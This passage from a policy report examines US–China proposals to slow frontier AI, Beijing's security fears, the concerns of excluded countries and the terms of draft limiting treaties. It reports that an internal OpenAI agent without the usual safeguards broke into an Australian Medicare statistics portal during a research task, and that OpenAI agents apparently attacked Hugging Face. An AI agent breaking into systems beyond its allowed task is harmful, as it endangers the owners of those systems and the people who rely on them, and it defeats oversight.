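Arithmetic shows why Amodei joined the two. A leading state that slows down alone keeps its lead only if the delay is shorter than the lead. Suppose China is six to seven months behind, as ChinaTalk estimates, and keeps working at full speed while American labs slow down. It will reach any given level of ability six to seven months after the American labs would have reached it at full speed. If those labs delay themselves by a year, China will get there at least five months before them.

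Amodei's delay of a year or two is longer than the current American lead. ChinaTalk estimates that the lead would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese labs could no longer follow closely behind American ones, which would cover a delay of one year but not two. Export controls and measures against distillation are meant to extend the lead enough to cover the delay. But the longer lead that makes a slowdown safe for the United States also puts China further behind.

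Chinese AI development would probably slow if American labs slowed, because Chinese labs learn from American models and would have fewer new ones to learn from. But an American official could not be sure of this, and inspectors might not discover secret work in time.

President Trump responded to the same fear by saying that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. The next day he called the efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

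Anthropic had described the danger earlier in two scenarios for 2028. In one, the democracies have a commanding lead because Washington tightened its controls on chips and disrupted distillation. In the other, Washington failed to act and the Chinese Communist Party is competitive near the frontier. Anthropic partly fears that China would then adopt AI faster across its economy and armed forces. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from ChinAI, a newsletter about Chinese AI, questions this. A country may well have good models and still be slow to use them, in which case near-parity would be less dangerous than Anthropic supposes.

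American officials also have reasons for distrust that don't depend on forecasts. A few days before the September essay, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. Distillation breaks no treaty, and many companies do it. But a government that believes a rival's companies are already taking its technology will want a lot of proof before it relies on them to slow down.

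### Beijing's answer

Chinese state media replied the next day, and the ministries soon after. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody (The Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry accused the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan describes this as a reply to Amodei, but The Korea Times reports that the ministry made a similar charge, of seeking a monopoly, in reply to the American accusations about distillation.

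The fullest answer came from the *Global Times*, a state-backed newspaper, which called the essay a "Cold War playbook". It said the essay's real purpose was to curb China through technological barriers, preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony", and keep China out of the global governance of AI. It objected most to the order of events it saw in Amodei's plan, in which the United States would first cut off China's supplies and widen the gap, and only then negotiate a conditional joint slowdown. *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展 環時：美國「科技右翼」端出冷戰劇本*, from the Hong Kong news site HK01, summarises the commentary at greater length.

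That summary of the plan is hostile but fairly accurate. The commentary also correctly said that Amodei wanted the controls to stop China from using an American slowdown to overtake. The two sides seem to understand each other about as well as the American and Japanese naval staffs did in 1921, when both had worked out what a 60 per cent ratio would mean in a war. If so, explaining American motives more clearly will not do much to reassure Beijing.

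The newspaper also warned that a slowdown that left out China, one of the largest and most open suppliers of AI, would be pointless and would raise the risk of losing control. This is the bargaining position of an excluded state that can build the weapon itself. But a country that complains of being left out of the rules is presumably willing to discuss some.

Ministries responded to an essay on a businessman's website, and Stan remarks that they treated it almost as White House policy. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute, one of three researchers interviewed by the *Global Times*, explained this by arguing that if people see AI as decisive for a country's safety and for civilisation itself, the companies that build it become "strategic infrastructure". Another of the three, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, which gives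 it a commercial reason to want them held back.

### How much of this is a security fear?

None of this proves that Chinese leaders are afraid. The *Global Times* has an agenda and chose its experts, and China would like to buy better chips whether or not it feels threatened. Amodei was a private citizen with no authority to offer anything, and the American president had rejected his plan too, so Beijing's rejection shows little about how it would treat a serious offer from Washington.

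Better evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, posted on 13 September. He wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now discover software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking, citing Anthropic's and OpenAI's technology. He considered this a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. He also thought that AI in hostile hands could threaten the country's political system and ideology, and that foreign spies were using it to harvest Chinese data. A security minister has an institutional interest in alarming people, but these are expectations of attack and coercion, which is what this report means by security fears.

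Chen's fears would be hard to ease with a slowdown, because he was describing tools that American companies already had, and a slowdown would restrict what they build next. A limit set at today's level could leave the United States with the means of attack while stopping China from building equivalent tools or defences against them. For a minister in his position, a slowdown might be worse than a race in which Chinese labs stay a few months behind.

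Some of the distrust also comes from people who do not speak for the state. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu expected AI to match him at his own specialised programming within a year, and said he kept working on AI because other companies would build such models anyway. He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI cheaply to everyone, and he especially did not want Anthropic to control it. But his complaint was mostly about who would share in the wealth, so it shows resentment of American dominance more clearly than fear of attack.

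### Would China ever accept second place?

In October, Salib and Simon Goldstein assumed that China would reject a pacing deal that left it permanently in second place. China's nuclear history mostly supports this assumption. It refused the Partial Test Ban Treaty about a year before its first test, and it has since declined arms control talks while its arsenal remains much smaller than the American one.

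In 1996, however, China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand, so the treaty would have kept China permanently behind in test data. China could accept this because it had nearly finished developing the smaller warheads it wanted, and because it needed only enough weapons to survive an attack and retaliate. Neither country has ratified the treaty, so it is weaker evidence than a limit in force. But it suggests that Chinese leaders will accept being behind if they believe they have enough.

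Nuclear planners can estimate how many warheads would survive a first strike, but nobody has a comparable estimate of how good a country's AI must be for its power grid and military networks to be safe from a rival with better AI. China might be secure at some distance behind if defence is easier than attack, but if a small lead can grow into a decisive one, no fixed distance would be safe, and Salib and Goldstein would be right about any deal that kept China behind. Even if China were safe, they could still be right, because leaders who have promised their people national revival may find a formal second place humiliating.

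### Threatening to throttle China

Salib and Goldstein conclude that to win a mutual deal, the United States must be ready to threaten to hold back China's AI progress. Tighter chip controls are the obvious means. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, published in March 2025, they had called international collaboration the rational American response to China's progress. In October 2026 they still wanted an agreement, but now thought China would have to be pressured into it.

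Their October article, subtitled "Trade Throttling for Pacing", differs from Amodei's plan by proposing a trade. Under Amodei's plan, the United States would keep its export controls while coordinating with China. A threat gives a government a reason to agree only if agreeing removes the threatened harm, so the controls give China no reason to slow down if it would face them either way.

In the earlier worked example, the lagging state had a 0.3 chance of catching up, and it valued racing at 39.6 and signing at 29.4. Suppose that throttling reduces that chance, and that second place is worth 30 if the leader lifts the controls after a deal but only 20 if it keeps them. The table shows how confident the lagging state must be, before it will sign, that the leader will lift the controls and not bring them back.

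| Chance of catching up under throttling | Value of racing | Confidence needed that the controls will go |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21.6 | 20% |
| 10% | 25.2 | 57% |
| 15% | 28.8 | 94% |
| 20% | 32.4 | No level is enough |

If the lagging state is certain that the controls will stay, it signs only once its chance of catching up falls to about 2 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that controls can replace trust only when they are very effective. If they are slightly less effective, the leader also needs a reputation for keeping its word, which it is unlikely to have after years of pressuring the other state.

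The United States has tried to throttle China's AI development by restricting sales of advanced chips since 2022, but by early 2025 DeepSeek had released a model that matched the recent American reasoning models. The restrictions have since become harder to get around, and the gap may be growing again. Even so, China's chance of catching up is probably well above 5 per cent.

Another doubt comes from Miller's finding that American sanctions over nuclear programs worked mainly as a threat, against governments that still had trade and aid to lose. The United States has already imposed many of its controls on China, so it can no longer threaten to impose them. If Congress passed the bills that Amodei supports, Washington would have fewer controls left to threaten, although it could still offer to repeal those laws.

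Supporters of export controls reasonably reply that removing them before a treaty would be worse, because a China with equal access to chips would have an excellent chance of winning the race and little reason to stop. They think the United States should keep its advantage until there is a treaty and then give it up as part of the treaty, as states do with weapons. That seems right, but it requires Washington to be willing to give something up, and neither of Amodei's essays names a control he would trade for Chinese restraint.

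Neither side could be sure that the other would keep to such a trade, either. The United States could restore the export controls in a day, after Chinese labs had lost a year of work. China could keep the chips it had received and resume training with them. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times that each country wants to keep the other from establishing a chokepoint over it. China would therefore gain more from supplies it could not easily lose, such as chipmaking equipment on its own soil, than from permission to buy chips each year. The United States would be much more reluctant to sell such supplies for the same reason.

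### Could either side do without a deal?

China might do better by waiting to sign. While American companies slow themselves down, it gets some of the benefit of a limit without promising anything in return. Its own chip industry may improve in the meantime, and its labs can keep following the American ones cheaply. In the worked example, a state whose chance of catching up is rising has a strong reason to postpone signing.

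But waiting helps China only if its position is improving. Forecasts in late November showed the gap widening to as much as nine months, and if AI is about to speed up AI research a lot, a lagging state that waits could end up negotiating from much further behind. Chinese officials must find this as hard to judge as anyone else. For now they lose little by waiting, because the American president has said he does not want a slowdown, so there is no deal to turn down.

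The United States might not need a deal either. *America First*, a newsletter essay, asks whether the United States could slow down alone, since it is the only country that can produce a frontier model. The case for coordination assumes that China might otherwise overtake the United States, but ChinaTalk's evidence on how closely Chinese labs follow American ones gives some reason to doubt that. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and that Washington could manage the Chinese threat in other ways.

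Anthropic's six-week delay is a modest test of this. It is about a fifth of the lag that ChinaTalk estimates, so Chinese labs would remain behind even if they lost no time. The lead would probably shrink by less than six weeks, because the delay applies only to pre-training, which now takes a small part of the leading labs' compute. The United States needs no concession from China for a delay of this length.

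Unless China slowed as well, a two-year American delay would outlast the American lead on any of ChinaTalk's figures, and a Chinese lab would reach the dangerous level instead of an American one. A unilateral delay can therefore postpone the danger by roughly the length of the lead. A longer postponement needs China's agreement, so anyone who wants one has to consider what China would want in return.

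### Does Beijing fear AI itself?

If Chinese leaders were frightened enough of losing control of their own AI systems, they might accept second place without any concession in return. They acknowledge the danger. Even the *Global Times* commentary granted that AI's rapid progress had created a risk of losing control, and that this was a problem for all humanity. Xi Jinping has called for a global framework for governing AI, though he has aimed it especially at developing countries and presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI.

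The statements of September 2026 suggest that China worries mainly about what foreigners could do to it with AI, and less about losing control of its own models. Chen's essay was about the foreign threat, and neither he nor Guo offered to slow Chinese labs in the remarks The Korea Times reported. The *Global Times* mentioned loss of control mainly as a reason not to leave China out. A government that feared its own models would have reason to restrain its companies whatever the Americans did, and might even welcome being held back a little.

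Public statements are not a reliable guide to private beliefs, and a government about to negotiate would be unwise to reveal that it would slow down without getting anything in return. If Chinese officials began to delay their own companies' models and accepted some loss by doing so, that would be much stronger evidence of concern than anything they have said. The American record is hardly better, since American companies have accepted some short delays but their president has dismissed the whole idea.

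### What the September talks settled

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued before the September talks that a pacing deal would require mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust. It also thought other groups might not take the idea seriously until one of the two governments called it a priority, or at least a possibility. Neither government seems to have done so at the summit.

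On 25 September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. China's statement a day later used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. The two presidents would have another chance to meet in November, when China was due to host the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation leaders in Shenzhen. In his November essay, Amodei applauded the hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation.

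The incident channel addresses one Chinese fear. OpenAI took about a week to conclude that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Chen's ministry might reasonably have taken the break-in for an American attack, and a quick message from Washington could have prevented a dangerous response. The message would help only if Beijing believed it, and a government that had attacked on purpose would send the same one. Regular contact before an incident might make an honest warning easier to believe.

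Neither measure changes the balance of power. The United States kept its export controls, and both countries remained free to build more advanced AI. The channel could make an accident less dangerous, but it does nothing about a deliberate attack, which is the fear Chen described. Further talks would begin to address that fear if the two governments discussed which controls the United States might lift, what China would stop building in return, and how far behind China could be and still defend itself.

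## What do countries outside a US–China agreement fear, and can they undo it?

No other government took part in the September talks between Washington and Beijing. An excluded country may fear that an AI system it does not control will harm it, that it will come to depend on foreign AI whose owners can coerce it, or that the two powers will bar it from building its own. A US–China agreement to limit AI would probably make harm less likely, but it would not reduce the country's dependence on foreign AI, and it could bar the country from building its own. The country may therefore have good reasons both to want such an agreement and to resist it.

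### The break-in at an Australian health portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, then got into the Medicare portal, where it read parts of the program files and settings and created a small test file.

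OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The delay in telling Australia was more troubling. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs, but it did not write to the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it until the next day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the incident public on 24 September, Australian time. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), he said that he had expressed "extreme concern" to the head of OpenAI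 and that the company had taken "way too long" to tell his government.

Nobody was attacking Australia, so the incident does not by itself show that Australia has a security fear. But the Australian government did not know about it until a foreign company searched its own records and chose to report what it found. If a more capable agent had entered a power grid instead, the government might have spent those 83 days wondering which country had attacked it.

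The incident channel Washington and Beijing agreed to set up would not have helped, because it connects only those two governments. They also have not said what counts as an incident. The columnist in The Tribune says the 1963 hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. A limit on frontier AI would do more for Australia than a hotline, since slower progress would mean every country faced fewer dangerous agents, including countries that had not signed anything.

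### Dependence, and the end of a useful rivalry

Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, told a congressional committee that the defining question was who would control AI's industrial foundations and "who will be forced to depend on those who do". He was arguing for American leadership, New India Abroad reported, but a country without those foundations might well find the remark alarming. In December, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year. She wanted Europe to invest where dependence was most dangerous, according to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*.

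A country whose banks, hospitals and army run on rented models could lose them at short notice if it displeased the supplier. For now, customers can protect themselves by changing suppliers. The Brussels Times reports that American models' share of the traffic through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many different models, fell from about 70 to about 30 per cent in a year. For one of its models, DeepSeek charges 14 cents for the same amount of input text that costs five dollars with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenRouter's users are not typical customers, and American labs still dominate the expensive end of the market, but the cheaper models are good enough for many purposes.

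But most of the cheap alternatives are Chinese. If the two powers agreed to stop publishing the parameters of their best models, or to sell the models only to approved buyers, other countries would lose both suppliers at once. The Tribune's columnist thinks that competition for markets makes this collusion less likely and gives countries like India some leverage. A limit that calmed the rivalry would also reduce that leverage, so a country can fear an agreement even if it doesn't mention outsiders.

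### A new line between haves and have-nots

India, which objected to the two classes of state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, takes a similar position on AI. According to The Tribune, it argues that governance must not freeze the gap in capability. A rule against training any system more capable than today's best would formally apply to every country equally, but American and Chinese companies would already have reached the limit, while everyone else would still be below it and have no right to pass it.

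For most countries this is a remote worry, because they could not build a frontier model anyway. It matters more to France, Britain, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which have their own AI developers. As with China, whether it is a security fear depends on how good a country's AI must be for the country to defend itself.

### What these countries have done

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September, during the UN General Assembly. Other signatories listed by the President of the Republic of Finland included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kazakhstan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, and the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the UAE. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 signatory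 countries by the next day, one more than at the launch.

The signatories wanted companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The international institution they proposed would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. These demands are much more about harm than dependence, and Albanese signed them about two days after his office heard of the portal break-in. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, gave a similar reason in a post quoted by The Straits Times, saying that safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders.

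The Call is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* noted, and it does not openly ask for a slowdown. The United States and China did not sign. Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea, which are among the outsiders best able to build advanced AI or supply its parts, had not signed at the launch either. Apparently, the countries that would give up the most freedom under such rules were the least eager to ask for them.

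China has offered the excluded states the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America. No G7 or European Union member was a founder, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. A council makes the decisions and a secretariat carries them out. According to SESEC, the organisation's priorities are training and joint research, matching suppliers of AI with countries that need it, and supporting the UN's work.

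WAICO mainly offers access. Safety is one of its stated aims, but none of these priorities would limit what anyone builds. At the launch events in Shanghai, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that such technology "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). SESEC doubts that the organisation will be as open as this suggests. Most members have little AI technology of their own and may end up adopting Chinese standards, which would replace one kind of dependence with another.

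The American coalition, Pax Silica, is mostly about trade and supply chains. According to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, it began in December 2025 with seven countries and had 25 by the following August. In June it added a declaration on AI, whose signatories preferred pro-growth policies to strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). On 15 November ten members signed a further declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They described economic security as fundamental to national security and promised to cooperate on protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control".

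The members therefore do treat Pax Silica as a security matter, but it is meant to secure their supplies, chiefly against China, and does not protect them from the United States. Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, relays a Euronews report that France called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe", while the European Commission replied that the declaration was not legally binding. Tao writes for the state-backed *Global Times*, which had good reason to publicise the quarrel, but France's wish for technological independence is well known.

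Many governments have joined more than one of these groups. Kenya and South Africa signed the Call and belong to WAICO, Australia and Singapore signed the Call and belong to Pax Silica, and Kazakhstan has joined all three. In October China invited the European Commission to join WAICO, according to Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, which cites a Brussels news outlet. This supports the Tribune's view that rivalry gives outsiders some bargaining power. But joining any of these groups brings no promise of defence and no say in what Washington and Beijing agree between themselves.

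### What outsiders could do to a limit

Under earlier treaties, an outsider mattered if it could build the weapon quickly or threatened a member directly. For AI, the most obvious means is a large data centre. The UAE is probably the best-placed outsider, since it has money, energy and an agreement with the United States, announced in May 2025, for a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. But the chips are American and need American export licences. If the Emirati government broke with Washington, it could seize the chips in a day, but it would then lose repairs, software support and replacements.

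European countries are trying to build AI capacity that they would control. CursDeGuvernare reports that the French AI company Mistral and the Dutch company ASML have promised to develop computing infrastructure in Europe for training advanced models. Eighty other companies presented about thirty projects worth a little over three billion euros in total. Even with Mistral's and ASML's plans included, this is small compared with private investment in American AI. A country with a suitable site and enough electricity might need one or two years to build a large data centre, and satellites would probably detect it long before it was finished.

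Several smaller countries hold parts of the chip supply chain that nobody can easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits, and it relies on mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, South Korea makes most of the fast memory they need, and Japan supplies essential materials and equipment. None of these countries could produce an AI chip alone, and building a complete national chain might take a decade. They could do more damage to a US–China agreement by selling to a country that refused its limit. To keep chips from that country, Washington and Beijing would need help from the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan.

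Open-weight models can spread faster than any machine. Mistral and an Emirati institute have published models, as have many Chinese and American developers. Anyone with suitable hardware can keep copies, and no treaty can recall them. A competent team could adapt a model to a new purpose, including a dangerous one, within weeks. But an adapted model usually stays close to the original's ability, and Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the closed frontier. Countries outside the agreement could therefore use them to exceed a limit set well below today's frontier almost at once, but would have to develop them further to exceed one set at the frontier.

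Researchers and companies can also move. If a limit forbade certain work in California, some of the people doing it might accept offers from London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, or from Paris, Toronto, Singapore or Abu Dhabi. Manus, a company with Chinese founders that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Researchers could keep in practice abroad, as Germany's submarine designers did after 1919. They could move in a few months and would need less equipment than the designers did, but they would still need chips.

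### How long would a breakout take?

IFP estimates that each halving of compute sets a developer back about 3¼ months. On that estimate, if the members stop altogether, an outsider that keeps adding compute as fast as the leading labs used to would catch up in roughly the time it now lags behind. If the members only slow to half their former speed, the outsider would need about twice as long, because the gap would close half as fast.

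| Outsider's compute, relative to a leading lab's | Time to catch up if members stop | Time to catch up if members go at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| One sixteenth | 13 months | 26 months |
| One sixty-fourth | 19.5 months | 39 months |

Starting from a good open-weight model would shorten these times, while a country without a large data centre would need another year or two to build one. The least realistic assumption is that the outsider could keep buying chips. If the members cut off its supply, it might never catch up. Still, the table suggests that outsiders are a bigger threat to a complete halt than to a slowdown, because under a halt the level they have to reach stays fixed.

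An outsider that caught up would still have far less compute than the members. Once they noticed it, they could return to full speed, and with a year's warning they would probably stay ahead. But returning to full speed would end the agreement, so an outsider can end it by frightening one member into resuming work, even if the outsider never gains an advantage. China's missiles had a similar effect on the INF treaty. A member that had grown tired of its own restraint might also welcome the excuse.

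Most of these countries would also lose something by destroying the limit. Australia, for instance, would again be exposed to the kind of agent that entered its health portal. An outsider would destroy the limit only if it wanted its own frontier AI, or feared dependence, more than it feared the systems a renewed race would produce.

### Can two powers settle it and invite the rest later?

Supporters of a two-power agreement can point to the distribution of compute. A 2025 Epoch AI survey found that the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the AI supercomputers it covered, and China about 15 per cent. The survey missed many machines, but other countries' share is clearly small. Two governments can also negotiate faster than 190, which matters when the balance of power changes in months. Washington and Moscow settled much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty between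 themselves, and nearly every other state eventually joined. The Brussels Times regrets Europe's absence from the talks, but its statement that "rules without leverage are not governance" comes close to conceding the supporters' point.

This argument is right about most countries, but it is much weaker for those that supply the chip industry, because they may be able to block exports of machines that everyone else needs. The Netherlands has very little compute, but an agreement that relied on denying chips to outsiders could not work without the cooperation of Dutch export officials. The United States can press these suppliers to cooperate, since ASML's machines contain American parts, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all take part in Pax Silica. Taiwan also depends on the United States for help against a Chinese attack, so it would find it hard to refuse, and might find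 a US–China bargain especially frightening.

Inviting others later could also mean making concessions to more countries. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves each year, a project that only a superpower can afford today will cost an eighth as much in three years, and many more countries will be able to consider it. Those countries will want something in return for not pursuing it, as the non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did for forgoing nuclear weapons.

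A US–China agreement could probably begin without the rest of the world and last a few years if perhaps half a dozen states cooperated: the four main chip suppliers, and whichever of Britain, France and the UAE had the most compute. Nearly all of these states are friendly to the United States. China might find this the hardest part to accept, because an American company could move its forbidden work to a US ally that hadn't signed, and Chinese inspectors would have no right to follow it there. China would then have as much reason as the outsiders to want those countries in the agreement from the start.

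## Which treaty terms could meet these fears, and at what cost?

Researchers have drafted agreements that governments could start from. The most detailed, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction. Under the draft's fifteen articles, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines a narrower Secure Chips Agreement, under which the United States and its allies would sell the most advanced AI chips only to states whose AI regulation an international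 agency had certified.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommended a conditional treaty that would allow large training runs unless auditors found the risk unacceptable. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumed a cap like MIRI's and asked when the parties should relax it and how a party could leave the agreement.

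| Draft | What it limits | Terms for states outside | Terms for leaving or returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | No AI chips, and possible attack if they try to build superintelligence | 12 months' notice and surrender of AI chips |
| Belfield | Sales of the most advanced chips | No such chips until certified | A state that complies later can buy chips again |
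| Scholefield and colleagues | Models above a compute threshold, if audits find unacceptable risk | None listed | None listed |
| Finke | Compute used in training, for five years | Pressure to join | 4 months' notice |

### Equal caps and ratio limits

Article IV of the MIRI draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, whoever conducts it. This equal cap addresses a lagging state's fear that the leader will pull further ahead. But it requires a large sacrifice from the leader, and Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would mean giving up the American lead.

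But the cap applies only to new training, so companies could keep running the larger models they already had. By Belfield's figure, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the cap. A country that had never trained a model that large would have to accept that others kept theirs, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons.

This gap would close by itself if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a permitted training run could match GPT-4 after about two years and nine months. Article VIII is meant to prevent this by restricting research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. Without these restrictions, people might eventually train dangerous systems on ordinary computers.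 But the restrictions also preserve the lead of those who trained large models first. A lagging state could reasonably ask the leaders to delete their largest models, as Hughes offered to scrap battleships, although American companies would then lose their main products.

The cap also limits the size of each run, not the number of chips a country has. A country with sixteen times as many chips as its rival could do sixteen permitted runs in the time the rival needed for one, or operate sixteen times as many copies of an old model.

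A ratio limit on compute would deal with this. IFP estimated that each doubling of compute is worth about 3¼ months. On that estimate, the naval ratio of 5:3 would give the leader a lead of only 2.4 months, compared with 13 months at 16:1. Lowering both ceilings in proportion would not change the lead, because on this estimate it depends only on the ratio. A lagging state should therefore bargain harder over the ratio than states with weaker navies had to.

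A ratio of 4:1 would give the American labs a lead of 6½ months, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's present lag. If distillation stopped at the same time, the American lead would barely change. But to get from 16:1 to 4:1, the leading American labs would have to switch off three quarters of their chips, or the Chinese labs would have to acquire four times as many as they have. Washington would find either hard to accept.

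The conditional treaty would stop development of a model when it becomes dangerous, rather than when it reaches a certain size. The leader would normally reach the dangerous level first and have to pause, while a follower six months behind could continue for about six months until it reached the same level. Letting the follower catch up would address its fear of permanent second place, but would also make the leader dislike the treaty.

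It also depends on trusting the auditors. Scholefield and colleagues would give the decision to national AI safety institutes, but they note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. China would then have to accept an American institute's word that an American model was safe. They also concede testing is an immature science, so two honest institutes could disagree.

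### Sharing chips and benefits

Scholefield and colleagues consider benefit-sharing and trade the most promising incentives for countries that fear dependence to join, though their list of treaty provisions includes neither. The MIRI draft has a more specific provision in Article VI, under which the coalition would by default approve sales of AI chips between members. As a member, China could then buy chips that the United States now withholds, although the article does not require anyone to sell.

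Chipmaking equipment gets no such presumption. Each sale would need the consent of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Scher and colleagues explain that chips are useful for only a few years, whereas a factory could go on supplying a state long after that state had left the agreement. The precaution is sensible, but it means that China would get chips, which Washington could later stop supplying, and might not get the equipment to make its own if that happened.

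The same difficulty affects most forms of sharing. A country that receives a model's parameters is more secure than one that only rents the model, but it can also remove the safeguards or pass the model on. The nuclear bargain had a similar flaw, because help with the fuel cycle seems to have brought some countries closer to a bomb.

Narrow applications are the easiest to share. Article IV allows exemptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and a system that reads X-rays is little use for breaking into a power grid. Because such a system has so little use in a conflict, it also does little to protect the state that receives it.

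Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would go further and let a joint international laboratory train models that nobody else could. Lagging states would then have a share in the most advanced models. But their scientists could take the methods home, and Finke points out that the laboratory might become powerful relative to any single member. The conditional treaty does not exempt such a laboratory.

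### Denying chips to outsiders

The Secure Chips Agreement relies mainly on pressure. Belfield bases it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only under international safeguards. A state outside the agreement can't rely on stockpiled chips for long, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. Only a few states would have to take part, because only a few supply the chip industry.

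This addresses the members' fear that an outsider will build dangerous AI, and gives the outsider a way to join. Belfield argues that it would treat China better than existing export controls, which offer no way to join. But he acknowledges that China might still see it as hostile, and that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent the hierarchy. The arrangement would also give excluded states a reason to smuggle chips or develop their own. The leading state would lose sales and, over time, perhaps its control of the supply chain.

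MIRI's terms are harsher. Articles I and VI deny outsiders AI chips and the machines that make them, and restrict sales of other advanced chips. A state that joined would escape the embargo but gain little influence. Under Article IV, inspectors from both the United States and China must approve in writing any run above 10²² operations, a total that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach in about a week. A French or Indian company would therefore need the consent of two foreign governments for a fairly modest project.

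Under Article XIV, amendments take effect when the Executive Council agrees, and other members can only make recommendations. The smallest concession that would reassure these countries might be to give some of them a seat on the Council. The draft permits this, but the United States and China would then have to share their vetoes.

### Promises not to attack or coerce

None of these terms removes existing hacking tools, which Chen Yixin, China's security minister, seemed to fear most. A promise not to use AI against another state's power grid, hospitals or military command would address that fear more directly. The United States and China could extend the promise to every country, which would go further than the nuclear powers' negative assurances, which covered only non-nuclear states and mostly came with exceptions. The leading state would give up no chips, but its armed forces and intelligence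 services would lose options they value.

A government could break such a promise in secret. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal commercial secrets by hacking, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of doing so again. AI agents make blame even harder to assign, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

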